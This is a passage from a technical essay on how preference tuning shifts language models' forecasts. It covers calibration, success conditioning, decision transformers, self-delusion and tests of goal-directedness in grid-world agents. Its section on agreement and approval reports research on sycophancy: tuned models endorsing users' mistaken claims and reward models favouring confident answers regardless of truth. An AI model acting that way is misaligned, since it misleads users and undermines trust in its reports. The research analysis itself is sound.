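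Adding instruction data to pretraining barely changed how well Seed-OSS compressed text, so it seems a model can learn from instruction examples without getting worse at predicting other text.

The tilt should bias forecasts of what people do towards behaviour that raters approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this with 120 pairs of base and tuned models and 10,050 decisions people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. For each decision, they compared a model's probability for an option such as "accept" with what the person did. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The advantage remained when both models received the same prompt format.

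The result reversed in simpler settings. Tuned models predicted better about four times as often as base models in one-shot games, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. In the one-shot games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which each player's choice is the best response to the other's. People also tend to follow the equilibrium in these games, but in repeated games they retaliate, return favours and react to what has happened so far. Whether a bias towards approved behaviour improves or harms a forecast depends on whether people behave that way.

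Explicitly asking the tuned models to predict what a human would do did not help. With this prompt, base models still predicted people's behavior better in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

### Agreement and approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a mistaken claim. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that RLHF can increase sycophancy, so that a model's confidence follows the user's opinion rather than the facts.

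Because of the tilt, a small bias among raters could have this effect. Suppose the base model endorses a user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and raters prefer the endorsement in 55% of comparisons. By the formula for raters' choices, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.20. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of endorsement by 7.4, so the tuned model endorses the mistake 76% of the time.

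Raters may also reward a confident tone. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research by Leng and colleagues in which reward models often scored confident answers higher, whether or not they were right. Both biases make a statement more probable for reasons unrelated to its truth, in line with the first prediction. But neither shows that the model's own estimate of the truth has changed. That estimate might stay the same while the model's answers change, just as people who flatter their boss often don't believe what they say.

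### Whether the knowledge is lost

If tuning changes only how a model's estimates appear in its output, the original estimates should still be recoverable from its internal activity. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the tuned model's last hidden layer, which it uses to compute next-token probabilities, to the base model's last hidden layer. They then applied the base model's output layer to the result to calculate a confidence for each answer. Across three models and five sets of questions, the average calibration error fell from 37.0 points to 18.6. Scoring the answers with the base model itself gave a slightly lower error, 16.4 points. They trained the map without using correct answers, and it worked about as well on questions from other datasets.

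Much of the information needed to recover the lost calibration is therefore still in the tuned model, at least for factual questions with short answers. This does not show that the tuned model uses it. A hidden layer contains a lot of information about the question, and a map with millions of parameters may be using that to reconstruct the base model's estimate rather than finding one that the tuned model already has.

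*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) further trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, already tuned with reinforcement learning, using three methods on the same data. Supervised training restored good calibration. Reinforcement learning made the model more accurate but hardly changed its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and DPO had a similar effect. The supervised result is encouraging, but the model may have learned its calibration anew from the extra data.

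Li and colleagues got a less hopeful result for text in general. They trained base and tuned models further on each of their text collections, and the tuned models still predicted worse than the base models. The tuned models had lost some ability or could not easily recover it, so changes in expression probably explain the factual errors better than they explain the weaker prediction of arbitrary text.

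### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar mismatch in a model that acts. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a nine-by-nine grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid as text before every move. They analyzed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

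To estimate the model's beliefs, Okcu and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read the agent's position, the key and the door from the network's activations. To estimate its preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for values that would explain the moves the model made. The belief–action gap is then

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

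with both averages taken over the probes' estimate of the current state. If the best move is worth 2.0 on average and the model makes one worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5. A perfectly consistent agent has a gap of zero even if its beliefs are wrong.

They measured the gap when they forced the model to move at once and again after it had reasoned:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
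| Gap in states the probes had not seen in training | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.49 | 2.09 |
| Probe names the exact position, unseen states | 34.8% | 13.1% |

Reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its decoded beliefs about the grid even though those beliefs became less precise, so the improvement did not come from knowing the grid better. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. When its preferred move changed during reasoning, the accuracy of its reports about the grid changed at the same time in only 2.1% of cases.

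The estimated values are the weakest part of the method. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning, barely better than guessing among four directions, and 45.2% afterwards. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the model's preferences were estimated better, rather than because the model used its beliefs better. The results also can't show whether preference tuning caused the gap, because they don't include a comparison with an untuned version. Yuan and colleagues note that OpenAI has not released the base model.

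### Telling two stores from one

A network with separate beliefs and preferences can give exactly the same answers as one with a single biased distribution. Researchers can tell them apart only by looking inside the network or by changing something and observing the effect.

One test would train two copies of a base model with opposite rewards, one for endorsing a claim and the other for rejecting it. A probe fitted to the base model before this training would estimate the probability each copy assigns to the claim. If there is one biased distribution, the two estimates should move apart along with the answers. If beliefs are stored separately, the estimates should stay close together while the answers diverge.

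A stronger test would change the stored information directly. Altering a belief that the door is locked should change the model's forecasts, as well as its moves under any goal that requires using the door. Altering a preference should change its moves but not its forecasts. Both effects together would be good evidence that the model stores beliefs and preferences separately, because a single distribution can't change one without the other.

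Current methods are not precise enough for this. Okcu and colleagues could read from the activations how settled the model was on a move, but editing the activations toward a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random edit. The text a model has written so far largely determines what it does next, and changing the written reasoning was far more effective. Adding a single sentence that called the second-choice move correct usually changed the decision, even when the model gave its first choice a probability of at least 95%.

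A third possibility is that the network keeps a fairly accurate estimate, but tuning has biased the step that turns it into words. The linear map that Tan and colleagues found is compatible with this. Such a model would have a separate belief but no separate preference, only a tendency to skew its reports of that belief in a rewarded direction.

### Keeping forecasts and preferences apart

Developers can give a model separate outputs for its choice and its confidence. In RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers and then states a probability c that the answer is right. *CALIBER* (2026) describes the rewards in such methods as a payment for a correct answer combined with a penalty for the squared error of the stated confidence. With equal weights, this gives

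reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best report is c = p, and the expected reward is then p². The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its probability honestly. At p = 0.7, an honest report earns 0.49 on average and a claim of certainty earns 0.40. The answer can thus become as one-sided as the reward demands while the stated number remains a forecast.

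A model's stated confidence can match its average accuracy without showing users which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right on 70% of questions has no calibration error if it says "70%" every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a tendency toward this problem in RLCR and two similar methods. Calibration improved during training, but the models became worse at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. They tried few different confidence values per question, so training had few alternatives to reinforce. Adding a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, to teach the models to use a wider range of values, improved both calibration and the models' ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, without lowering accuracy.

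Another option is to keep the base model and use it to assign a probability to the tuned model's answer, as in the more accurate version of Tan and colleagues' method. This requires extra computation and access to the base model, which many companies don't release. The base model also makes errors, and on one set of reading questions the calibration error remained between 21 and 32 points. Since the base model learned from what people write, it may assign a high probability to a popular misconception. Li and colleagues suggest a broader division of labour, in which a system uses a predictive model to estimate what is likely to happen and a tuned model to choose the action.

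The third approach is to label good and bad text during pretraining, which Korbak and colleagues tested in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). Korbak reports in his thesis that using feedback from the start tended to work better than adding it only in supervised fine-tuning. Training still uses the ordinary prediction loss, so the argument for calibration still applies, but to each label separately.

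The labels also let a developer recover an unbiased forecast. In the earlier example, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 50% after the "good" label and 10% after the "bad" one. If 40% of passages carry the "good" label, the forecast for text in general is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. A developer can add the "good" label to the prompt to act on the preference, or average over both labels to forecast. How well this separates the preference from the forecast depends on the quality of the scores. If the scorer measures politeness, the "good" label selects polite text even when it is false.

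## Conditioning on success compared with choosing well

When a developer adds a "good" label to a prompt, the model predicts what usually appears in text that turned out well. When the model acts as an agent, this means doing what it would have done if it had succeeded, which can be a poor way to choose. A common action may appear in most successes just because the agent takes it often, and a bad gamble may appear among the biggest successes because it occasionally works.

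### Habits that survive the filter

Suppose that when a test fails, a coding agent reruns it 90% of the time, which works 30% of the time because the test is unreliable. Otherwise it looks for the fault in the code, which works 90% of the time. In 100 attempts, rerunning the test produces 27 successes and looking for the fault produces 9. An agent that conditions on success therefore reruns the test in 27 cases out of 36, or 75% of the time, even though looking for the fault is more likely to work.

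The conditioned agent still does better than the original, succeeding 45% of the time instead of 36%. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning on a yes-or-no success never lowers the success rate. For a single decision, the relative gain equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. The rise from 36% to 45% is a relative gain of 0.0324/0.1296, or 25%. The gain is small when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and conditioning raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

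Conditioning is especially cautious about rare actions. Russo shows that it makes the largest estimated improvement within a limit on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared relative change in the action probabilities. This is stricter than the same limit on KL divergence. If the original policy takes an action once in a million tries, a KL limit of 1 lets a new policy take it up to 9.5% of the time, while a chi-squared limit of 1 lets it do so only 0.1% of the time.

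The influence of habit fades if the agent conditions on success repeatedly, each time starting from its latest policy:

| Rounds of conditioning | Reruns the test | Looks for the fault | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 36% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 90% | 84% |

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that this process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes takes. Convergence can be slow when the two best actions have similar success rates. For example, if the rates are 49.5% and 50.5%, the better action needs about 110 rounds to go from a probability of 50% to 90%.

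KL-regularized reinforcement learning also favours habits, but β controls how strongly. With a reward of 1 for success, the optimal policy reruns the test 83% of the time at β = 1 and 2% of the time at β = 0.1. One round of success conditioning has the same effect as β ≈ 0.55.

Whether the habit does any harm depends on what causes the failures. Suppose a model writes proofs, using either a familiar method that it carries out correctly 30% of the time or a rare method that it carries out correctly 90% of the time. The filtered model uses the familiar method 75% of the time, just as the agent reruns the test. But its proofs are always correct, because conditioning also changes every later step of the proof. Russo notes that when the model writes the whole text itself, success involves no outside luck that conditioning would need to reproduce. The coding agent can copy only the decision to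 rerun the test, not the luck that made the test pass. A network that cannot carry out the later steps reliably has a similar problem, even if it writes every word.

### Reweighting actions or reweighting luck

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives 0, so its average reward is 0.5. The base policy chooses each action half the time, and β = 1.

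If the agent reweights whole trajectories, which include both its action and what happens afterwards, each action's weight is the average of exp(r) over its outcomes:

A: exp(1) = 2.72

B: 0.1 · exp(5) + 0.9 · exp(0) = 15.74

The agent then chooses B 85% of the time. If it reweights only its actions and leaves chance as it is, each action's weight is the exponential of its average reward:

A: exp(1) = 2.72

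B: exp(0.5) = 1.65

It now chooses A 62% of the time. The change comes entirely from using exp(E[r]) instead of E[exp r]. In the reweighted trajectories, B yields its reward 94% of the time instead of 10%, so an agent that believed them would expect an average reward of 4.17. It would actually average 0.57, less than the base policy's 0.75.

A smaller β makes the difference larger. At β = 0.5, reweighting whole trajectories gives B a probability of 99.7%, while reweighting only the actions gives A 73%. Rosas and colleagues show that when the reweighting is weak, the value of an action is its average reward plus the variance of the reward divided by 2β, so the agent favors actions with less predictable rewards.

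In his tutorial on control as inference, Levine finds the same problem in tasks with many steps. If an agent conditions entire trajectories on the optimality variable, its value for an action includes log E[exp(V)], where V is the value of the next state. One excellent outcome can then outweigh many bad ones that are much more likely, so the agent behaves as if it had some control over chance. Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed, so that the agent can change the probabilities of its actions but not of what follows them. The term then becomes the ordinary average, E[V].

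This correction means giving up the exact posterior. The agent instead looks for the closest distribution that its actions could produce, which in the example still has a KL divergence of 1.44 from the posterior. More training cannot close this gap, as in the earlier search-engine example. Active inference also avoids the problem, because expected free energy scores each plan using a forecast that the preferences don't change.

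Conditioning on whole trajectories lowered the average reward here, which may seem to contradict Russo's proof. But "success" in this case was an invented event with a probability proportional to exp(r), and that event did become more likely. Russo suggests a definition that matches the reward better. After scaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1, one marks each trajectory as a success with a probability equal to its reward. The choice of definition changes the result completely:

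| What the agent conditions on | Probability of A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base policy) | 50% | 0.75 |
| Whole trajectory weighted by exp(r) | 15% | 0.57 |
| Action weighted by exp(E[r]) | 62% | 0.81 |
| Success with probability r/5 | 67% | 0.83 |
| Success means earning more than 1 | 0% | 0.50 |

### Asking a predictor for a high score

A decision transformer turns this kind of conditioning into a method for choosing actions. Developers train a network on records of past behaviour to predict each action from the events so far and the total reward that followed. To use it, they enter a high target reward and carry out the actions the network predicts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller, non-transformer network did as well on most of a set of movement tasks, so the conditioning seems to matter more than the architecture.

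A decision transformer with a target of 5 would always choose B in the example, because nothing else ever paid 5. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem in a game with one safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the records contain each action equally often, a third of the attempts that earned exactly 1 used this gamble. A decision transformer with a target of 1 therefore chooses this gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. Even with the best target Paster and colleagues found, it earned −0.02 on average, compared with 1 for the safe action.

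In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the decision transformer performed about the same with 5% of the data as with all five million frames. Paster and colleagues prove that a predictor can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on the target leaves the environment's behaviour unchanged. Their alternative, ESPER, groups past attempts so that an attempt's group gives no information about the environment's random outcomes, then labels each attempt with its group's average reward. In the example with A and B, every choice of B would be labelled 0.5, including those that gave a reward of 5, so a request for a reward of 1 would lead to A. ESPER won 81% of the 2048 games, compared with 57% for the decision transformer.

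High targets do not always lead to worse choices. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, of which one had an average reward of 0.9 and the rest had highly variable rewards averaging 0.5. Counting only rewards above a fairly high threshold as successes worked better than Russo's reward-matched labels, because the best option reliably passed the threshold. When the threshold was too high, the method began to favour options whose rewards were low on average but occasionally very large.

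The same risk applies to a language model that learns from transcripts labelled "successful", because the label contains information about the task as well as the behaviour. Suppose that half of all bugs are simple, and that an agent fixes 90% of the simple ones and 10% of the hard ones. Among the successful transcripts, 90% involve a simple bug. If a developer puts the label "successful" at the top of a new task, the model may therefore predict a simple bug and skip a careful investigation, although the bug still has only a 50% chance of being simple.

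*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups RLHF and DPO with decision transformers as ways of conditioning on preferred outcomes. This fits the mathematics of the tilted distribution when a model writes a complete answer by itself. It fits less well when the model uses tools, because reinforcement learning runs the tools and counts the failures. If a model tries B ten times, it will typically get a reward of 5 once and nothing nine times, and training compares the average of 0.5 with the reward from A. The nine failures are left out when a network is trained only on the best transcripts.

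Russo shows that, with a yes-or-no reward, the first small step of training on a model's own successes is the same as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, except for its size. The two methods then diverge, because reinforcement learning collects new attempts from the updated model, while supervised training keeps moving towards the original model's successes. As a result, the original model's habits have less lasting influence in reinforcement learning.

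### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A predictor can also make wrong predictions by treating its own actions as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. They imagine two closed boxes, one with a prize inside and one with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But in the records the opened box always contained the prize, so once the model has picked a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%.

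The expert's choice was good evidence because the prize's location caused it, whereas nothing about the boxes caused the model's choice. The same problem can arise when a model writes text. Doctors who state a patient's blood type in a letter have usually checked the records, so the statement is reliable. If a model drafts such a letter without the records, it may write "type A" because that type is common. That sentence is then in the model's context and looks like a doctor's, so the model may recommend treatment based on it.

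The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which are events that the model has set from outside the process it is predicting. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the model's action and o the result. Then

Action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The intervention formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken action a. The model can still learn about θ from the results of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

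Ortega and colleagues tested both rules on five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model's data plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats its own choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, because the choice is stronger evidence for machine 3 than the loss is against it. After five losses in a row on machine 3, the probability is 89%. If the model treats its choices as interventions, one loss lowers the probability to 8%, and five lower it to 0.1%.

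The simulations gave similar results. A model that treated its actions as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of those, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, won five times and never tried the best machine. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it chose the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds in all three runs.

The intervention rule is a form of Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. The agent therefore takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best. The posterior in control as inference generally doesn't match that probability. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' example of a new option worth either 2 or −2, Thompson sampling tries the option half the time until it learns the option's value, whereas control as inference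 almost never tries it.

Teaching a language model to make this distinction is harder than writing the formula. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act first, then asking an expert who knows the hidden fact what they would have done at that point. The model learns to predict the expert's answer, but its own action stays in the context. Recordings of an expert are not enough, because the recorded expert never had to continue from the model's mistakes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar failure in imitating a human driver. Road hazards make the driver brake, which turns on a dashboard light. The imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is on, so its own braking can make it keep braking.

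Training a model on its own attempts can help even without an expert. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), a model tried to open a padlock with a 15-digit binary code whose last five digits changed with each game. The model could not know these digits, although the players in its training data had entered them correctly. Further training on its own attempts reduced the model's delusion that the digits it guessed were correct, because those attempts included wrong guesses.

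Self-delusion requires a hidden fact, and Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the context already reveals what the expert knew. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) reports an experiment consistent with this. The researchers gave 64 numbers from a bell curve to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and asked for more numbers from the same source. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but its later numbers moved back towards 10. When Llama received only the 64 numbers it had generated as examples, its next number averaged 9.4. Llama's own output seems to have corrected its early error rather than added to it.

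Yan and colleagues suggest that outside text is less familiar to models than their own, so they rely more on prior expectations at first. In a second task, where the models estimated people's heights, their internal activity predicted upcoming numbers better as the sequence grew. But the evidence for the correction is mixed. When the average was 30 or −30, Llama's first number was further from the truth after its own examples, and Qwen showed no statistically significant differences between the two kinds of examples. Yan and colleagues did not test ordinary prose, where a model is more likely to lack facts it needs.

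### Which kinds of tuning inherit these faults

Prompting a model with a success label can have all three faults. It preserves the model's existing habits, favours luck if the label marks unusually high scores, and does not distinguish the model's guesses from an expert's knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations is most prone to self-delusion, because experts often know things that never appear in the text.

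Fine-tuning a model on its own successful transcripts also keeps the habits, although repeated rounds weaken them. A fair yes-or-no check does not favour gambles, but filtering can make a lucky guess look like knowledge. If a model opens boxes at random and developers keep only the transcripts where it finds a prize, every guess in the training data is right. A model trained to predict the tool's results as well as its own words will then predict a prize in any box it opens. Leaving tool output out of the loss, as Chang and colleagues did in their supervised stage, avoids this.

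DPO has a different weakness when people compare transcripts that involve chance. It learns how often an action wins a comparison but almost nothing about how much it wins by. Suppose raters compare what A and B earned and choose by the usual formula. They prefer A 73% of the time when B pays nothing and 2% of the time when B pays 5, or 66% of the time overall. With β = 1 and equal base probabilities, DPO therefore chooses A 66% of the time, so here it does not favor B for its occasional large prize. But if B's prize were 50, B would earn five times as much as A on average, and DPO would still choose A about 66% of the time.

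Reinforcement learning with real tools largely avoids the preference for luck if it averages over enough attempts. A KL penalty preserves the model's habits to a degree set by β. Without a penalty, habits mainly affect which actions the model tries. Reinforcement learning can also reduce self-delusion, but only if the reward depends on the hidden fact. If neither the model writing a medical letter nor the grader can see the patient's records, an invented blood type may score as well as the true one.

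## Whether conditioning on preferred outcomes makes a predictor an agent

A model that conditions on success often behaves as if it were trying to succeed, even though old habits and lucky outcomes distort its choices. A simple argument concludes that such a model is an agent:

1. Conditioning on a preferred outcome makes a model favour the outputs that lead to that outcome.
2. To favour actions for the sake of their outcomes is to have a goal.
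3. A system that acts on its goals is an agent, so the conditioned model is an agent.

The support for step 1 comes from Bayes' rule:

P(output | success) = π0(output) · P(success | output) / P(success)

Conditioning on success makes an output more probable exactly when success is more likely given that output than on average. But an output can be correlated with success without causing it. Accounts of successful expeditions mention celebratory dinners more often than accounts of failed ones, so conditioning on success makes a base model more likely to include a dinner in its plan. A person who wanted the expedition to succeed would plan the dinner only if it helped.

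A further difficulty is that a prompt can condition a language model only on what text says, whether or not it is true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the model to a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process by which events become text on the internet and then training data. If the prompt says "the plan succeeded", the model conditions on a document that contains those words, which could be a press release or a novel as well as an honest report. Training on checked results is more reliable because it conditions, for example, on code having passed its tests rather than on someone having written that it did.

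Step 2 depends on what "for the sake of" means. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug would, but stopping water is not the reason for its size. Researchers have proposed several ways to tell a goal from an accidental effect.

### Four tests for a goal

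In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an observer predicts a system's behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and goals, and the assumption is justified to the extent that the predictions are good. For example, someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still predict many of its moves by assuming that it is trying to win.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They imagine agents that pursue a given goal with every level of skill. An agent with skill k chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(k · U(a)), where U(a) is the action's expected utility. This is the tilted distribution with a uniform base model and k in place of 1/β. The score is how much better the best-fitting agent of this kind predicts the system's actions than random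 guessing does:

MEG = max over k of E[log π_k(a)] − log(1/n)

Here n is the number of available actions. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The score is zero if the actions cannot affect the outcome.

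The measure is unsigned, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which is negative when a policy does worse than chance. Consider the coding agent that either reruns a failed test or looks for the fault. The original agent scores −0.37 for the goal of passing the test, because it mostly chooses the less effective action, rerunning the test. After one round of conditioning on success, it scores −0.13. Its behaviour has moved towards the goal, but assuming that it is trying to pass the test still predicts its choices worse than a coin toss would. The score becomes positive only after the third round.

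Measured against the agent's old habits instead of random guessing, the first round already scores 0.09, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. Conditioning therefore pushes a model towards an outcome. Whether the resulting behaviour looks goal-directed depends on how strong the push is and where the model started.

Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their version of the mouse example, the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended only 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right then gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it should start going left. A rock in a pipe fails the test because it would not change size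 if the pipe were wider.

By this test, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

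A fourth test, drawn from active inference, is whether the system perceives the effects of its actions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models fit the theory except that the loop from action back to perception is mostly open. A model's words change the world, because people follow its plans and publish its text, but the model was trained on earlier text and rarely observes the results. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways the loop could close between one version of a model and the next. Developers could train new models on web pages that older models wrote, fine-tune them on conversations with users, or update a model continuously while people use it.

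According to Kulveit and colleagues, Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues see a deeper difference in that living things learn their models of the world by acting in it for a purpose, which grounds what they know and gives them a sense that things matter. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree and may mostly disappear as feedback becomes faster. They also expect feedback to help a model recognize itself. Similarly, a person who could see only the video from dozens of security cameras could wave a hand to find out which one showed them.

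### Three systems under the four tests

Suppose someone gives a base model the text "The museum moved its collection without a single breakage. This was the plan:". If we assume the writer wants to protect the collection, we can better predict the next lines, which will probably mention padded crates. But if the prompt says every vase arrived in pieces, the same network describes careless movers. Assuming a goal of protecting the collection therefore helps predict the first document but is of little use for predicting the network's behavior in general.

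A tuned chat model is different because the assumption that it will try to help holds across a very wide range of prompts. With a coding model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, we can even predict what it will do after an unexpected error, including steps that nobody could have listed in advance, by assuming that it is trying to make the tests pass.

| Test | Base model prompted with "the plan succeeded" | Tuned chat model | Tool-using model after reinforcement learning |
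|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming a goal helps to predict it | Within one prompt | Across most prompts | Across most tasks, including after setbacks |
| It adapts when its actions have different effects | Sometimes, if the prompt describes the change | Often, if the user describes the change | Often, even if it has to discover the change |
| Its measured goal-directedness is above zero | Only if someone carries out the plan | Depends on which outcome one measures | Yes, in simple tasks |
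| It perceives the effects of its actions | No | Only through the user's replies | Yes, during the task |

Most of these entries follow from how the systems work rather than from experiments. The entries on adaptation also go beyond what Kenton and colleagues concluded about frozen policies. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. A language model with frozen weights can be given the same information in its prompt. Suppose a model is told that a heater's controls are reversed and the room is cold. If it turns the dial down, it has adapted to the change, whereas turning the dial up would only repeat what people usually do.

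Measuring a chat model's goal-directedness requires choosing an outcome outside its text. In a form of the triviality objection, MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal very little. A better outcome would be, for example, whether the user's computer works after the conversation. The measurement would also have to account for the user's instructions, because a model that repairs computers for one person and writes poems for another may seem to have no consistent goal when judged only by the results.

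A prompt about success gives the base model few of these features, but the tool-using model has most of them even if developers train it without a KL penalty, and so without a Bayesian posterior as the target. Conditioning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. Agency depends more on whether the model gets feedback from the world and whether its training depends on what its own actions achieve.

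### Goal-directedness in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) looks for a goal in both the behaviour and the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, the open reasoning model that Okcu and colleagues also used. The model saw a text map of a grid and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

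The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. In open grids of any size it made no mistakes, while in the most maze-like grids only 66.6% of its moves were optimal. Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, so the model was not just following a habit such as moving right.

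When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In another test, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

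Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a habit from training was competing with the goal in the prompt, much as a habit prior competes with a preference in active inference. The goal "reach the exit" predicts most of the model's moves, and adding "collect keys" predicts more of them. An observer who uses the intentional stance must either attribute a second goal to the model or call its moves toward keys a mistake.

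A wrong move may also be sensible given a false belief about the grid. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified around 70% of the squares correctly but located the model and the goal imprecisely. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

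This figure should be read with some caution because two of the four directions in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The reconstructed maps also explained the model's moves less well overall than the real grids did, with 82.5% of moves optimal on the reconstructed maps and 86.9% on the real ones, averaged over the grid sizes.

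The researchers also found signs of planning. From the model's activity before it reasoned, they could predict its next move 41.5% of the time (25% by chance) and its next five moves in order 7.3% of the time (0.1% by chance). After it reasoned, they could predict the next move 66.5% of the time, but the longer plan became harder to predict. The map also became less accurate, which fits Okcu and colleagues' finding that reasoning made the decoded beliefs less precise.

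It is less clear whether the model uses this map or plan. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Like Okcu and colleagues, they had no untuned version of the model for comparison.

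The grid is a very simple task by late 2026 standards. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

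To finish a freelance project, a model has to keep choosing steps that serve the client's request, even after some of them fail. Assuming that such a model is trying to finish the project is very useful for predicting what it will do, so the model does well on Dennett's test. But a success rate depends on skill as well as goal-directedness, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% could mean that models have become more skilled rather than more goal-directed. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Everitt and colleagues that separates the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow. In those tests, goal-directedness differed measurably from performance and was consistent across tasks.

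### Simulators and the characters they portray

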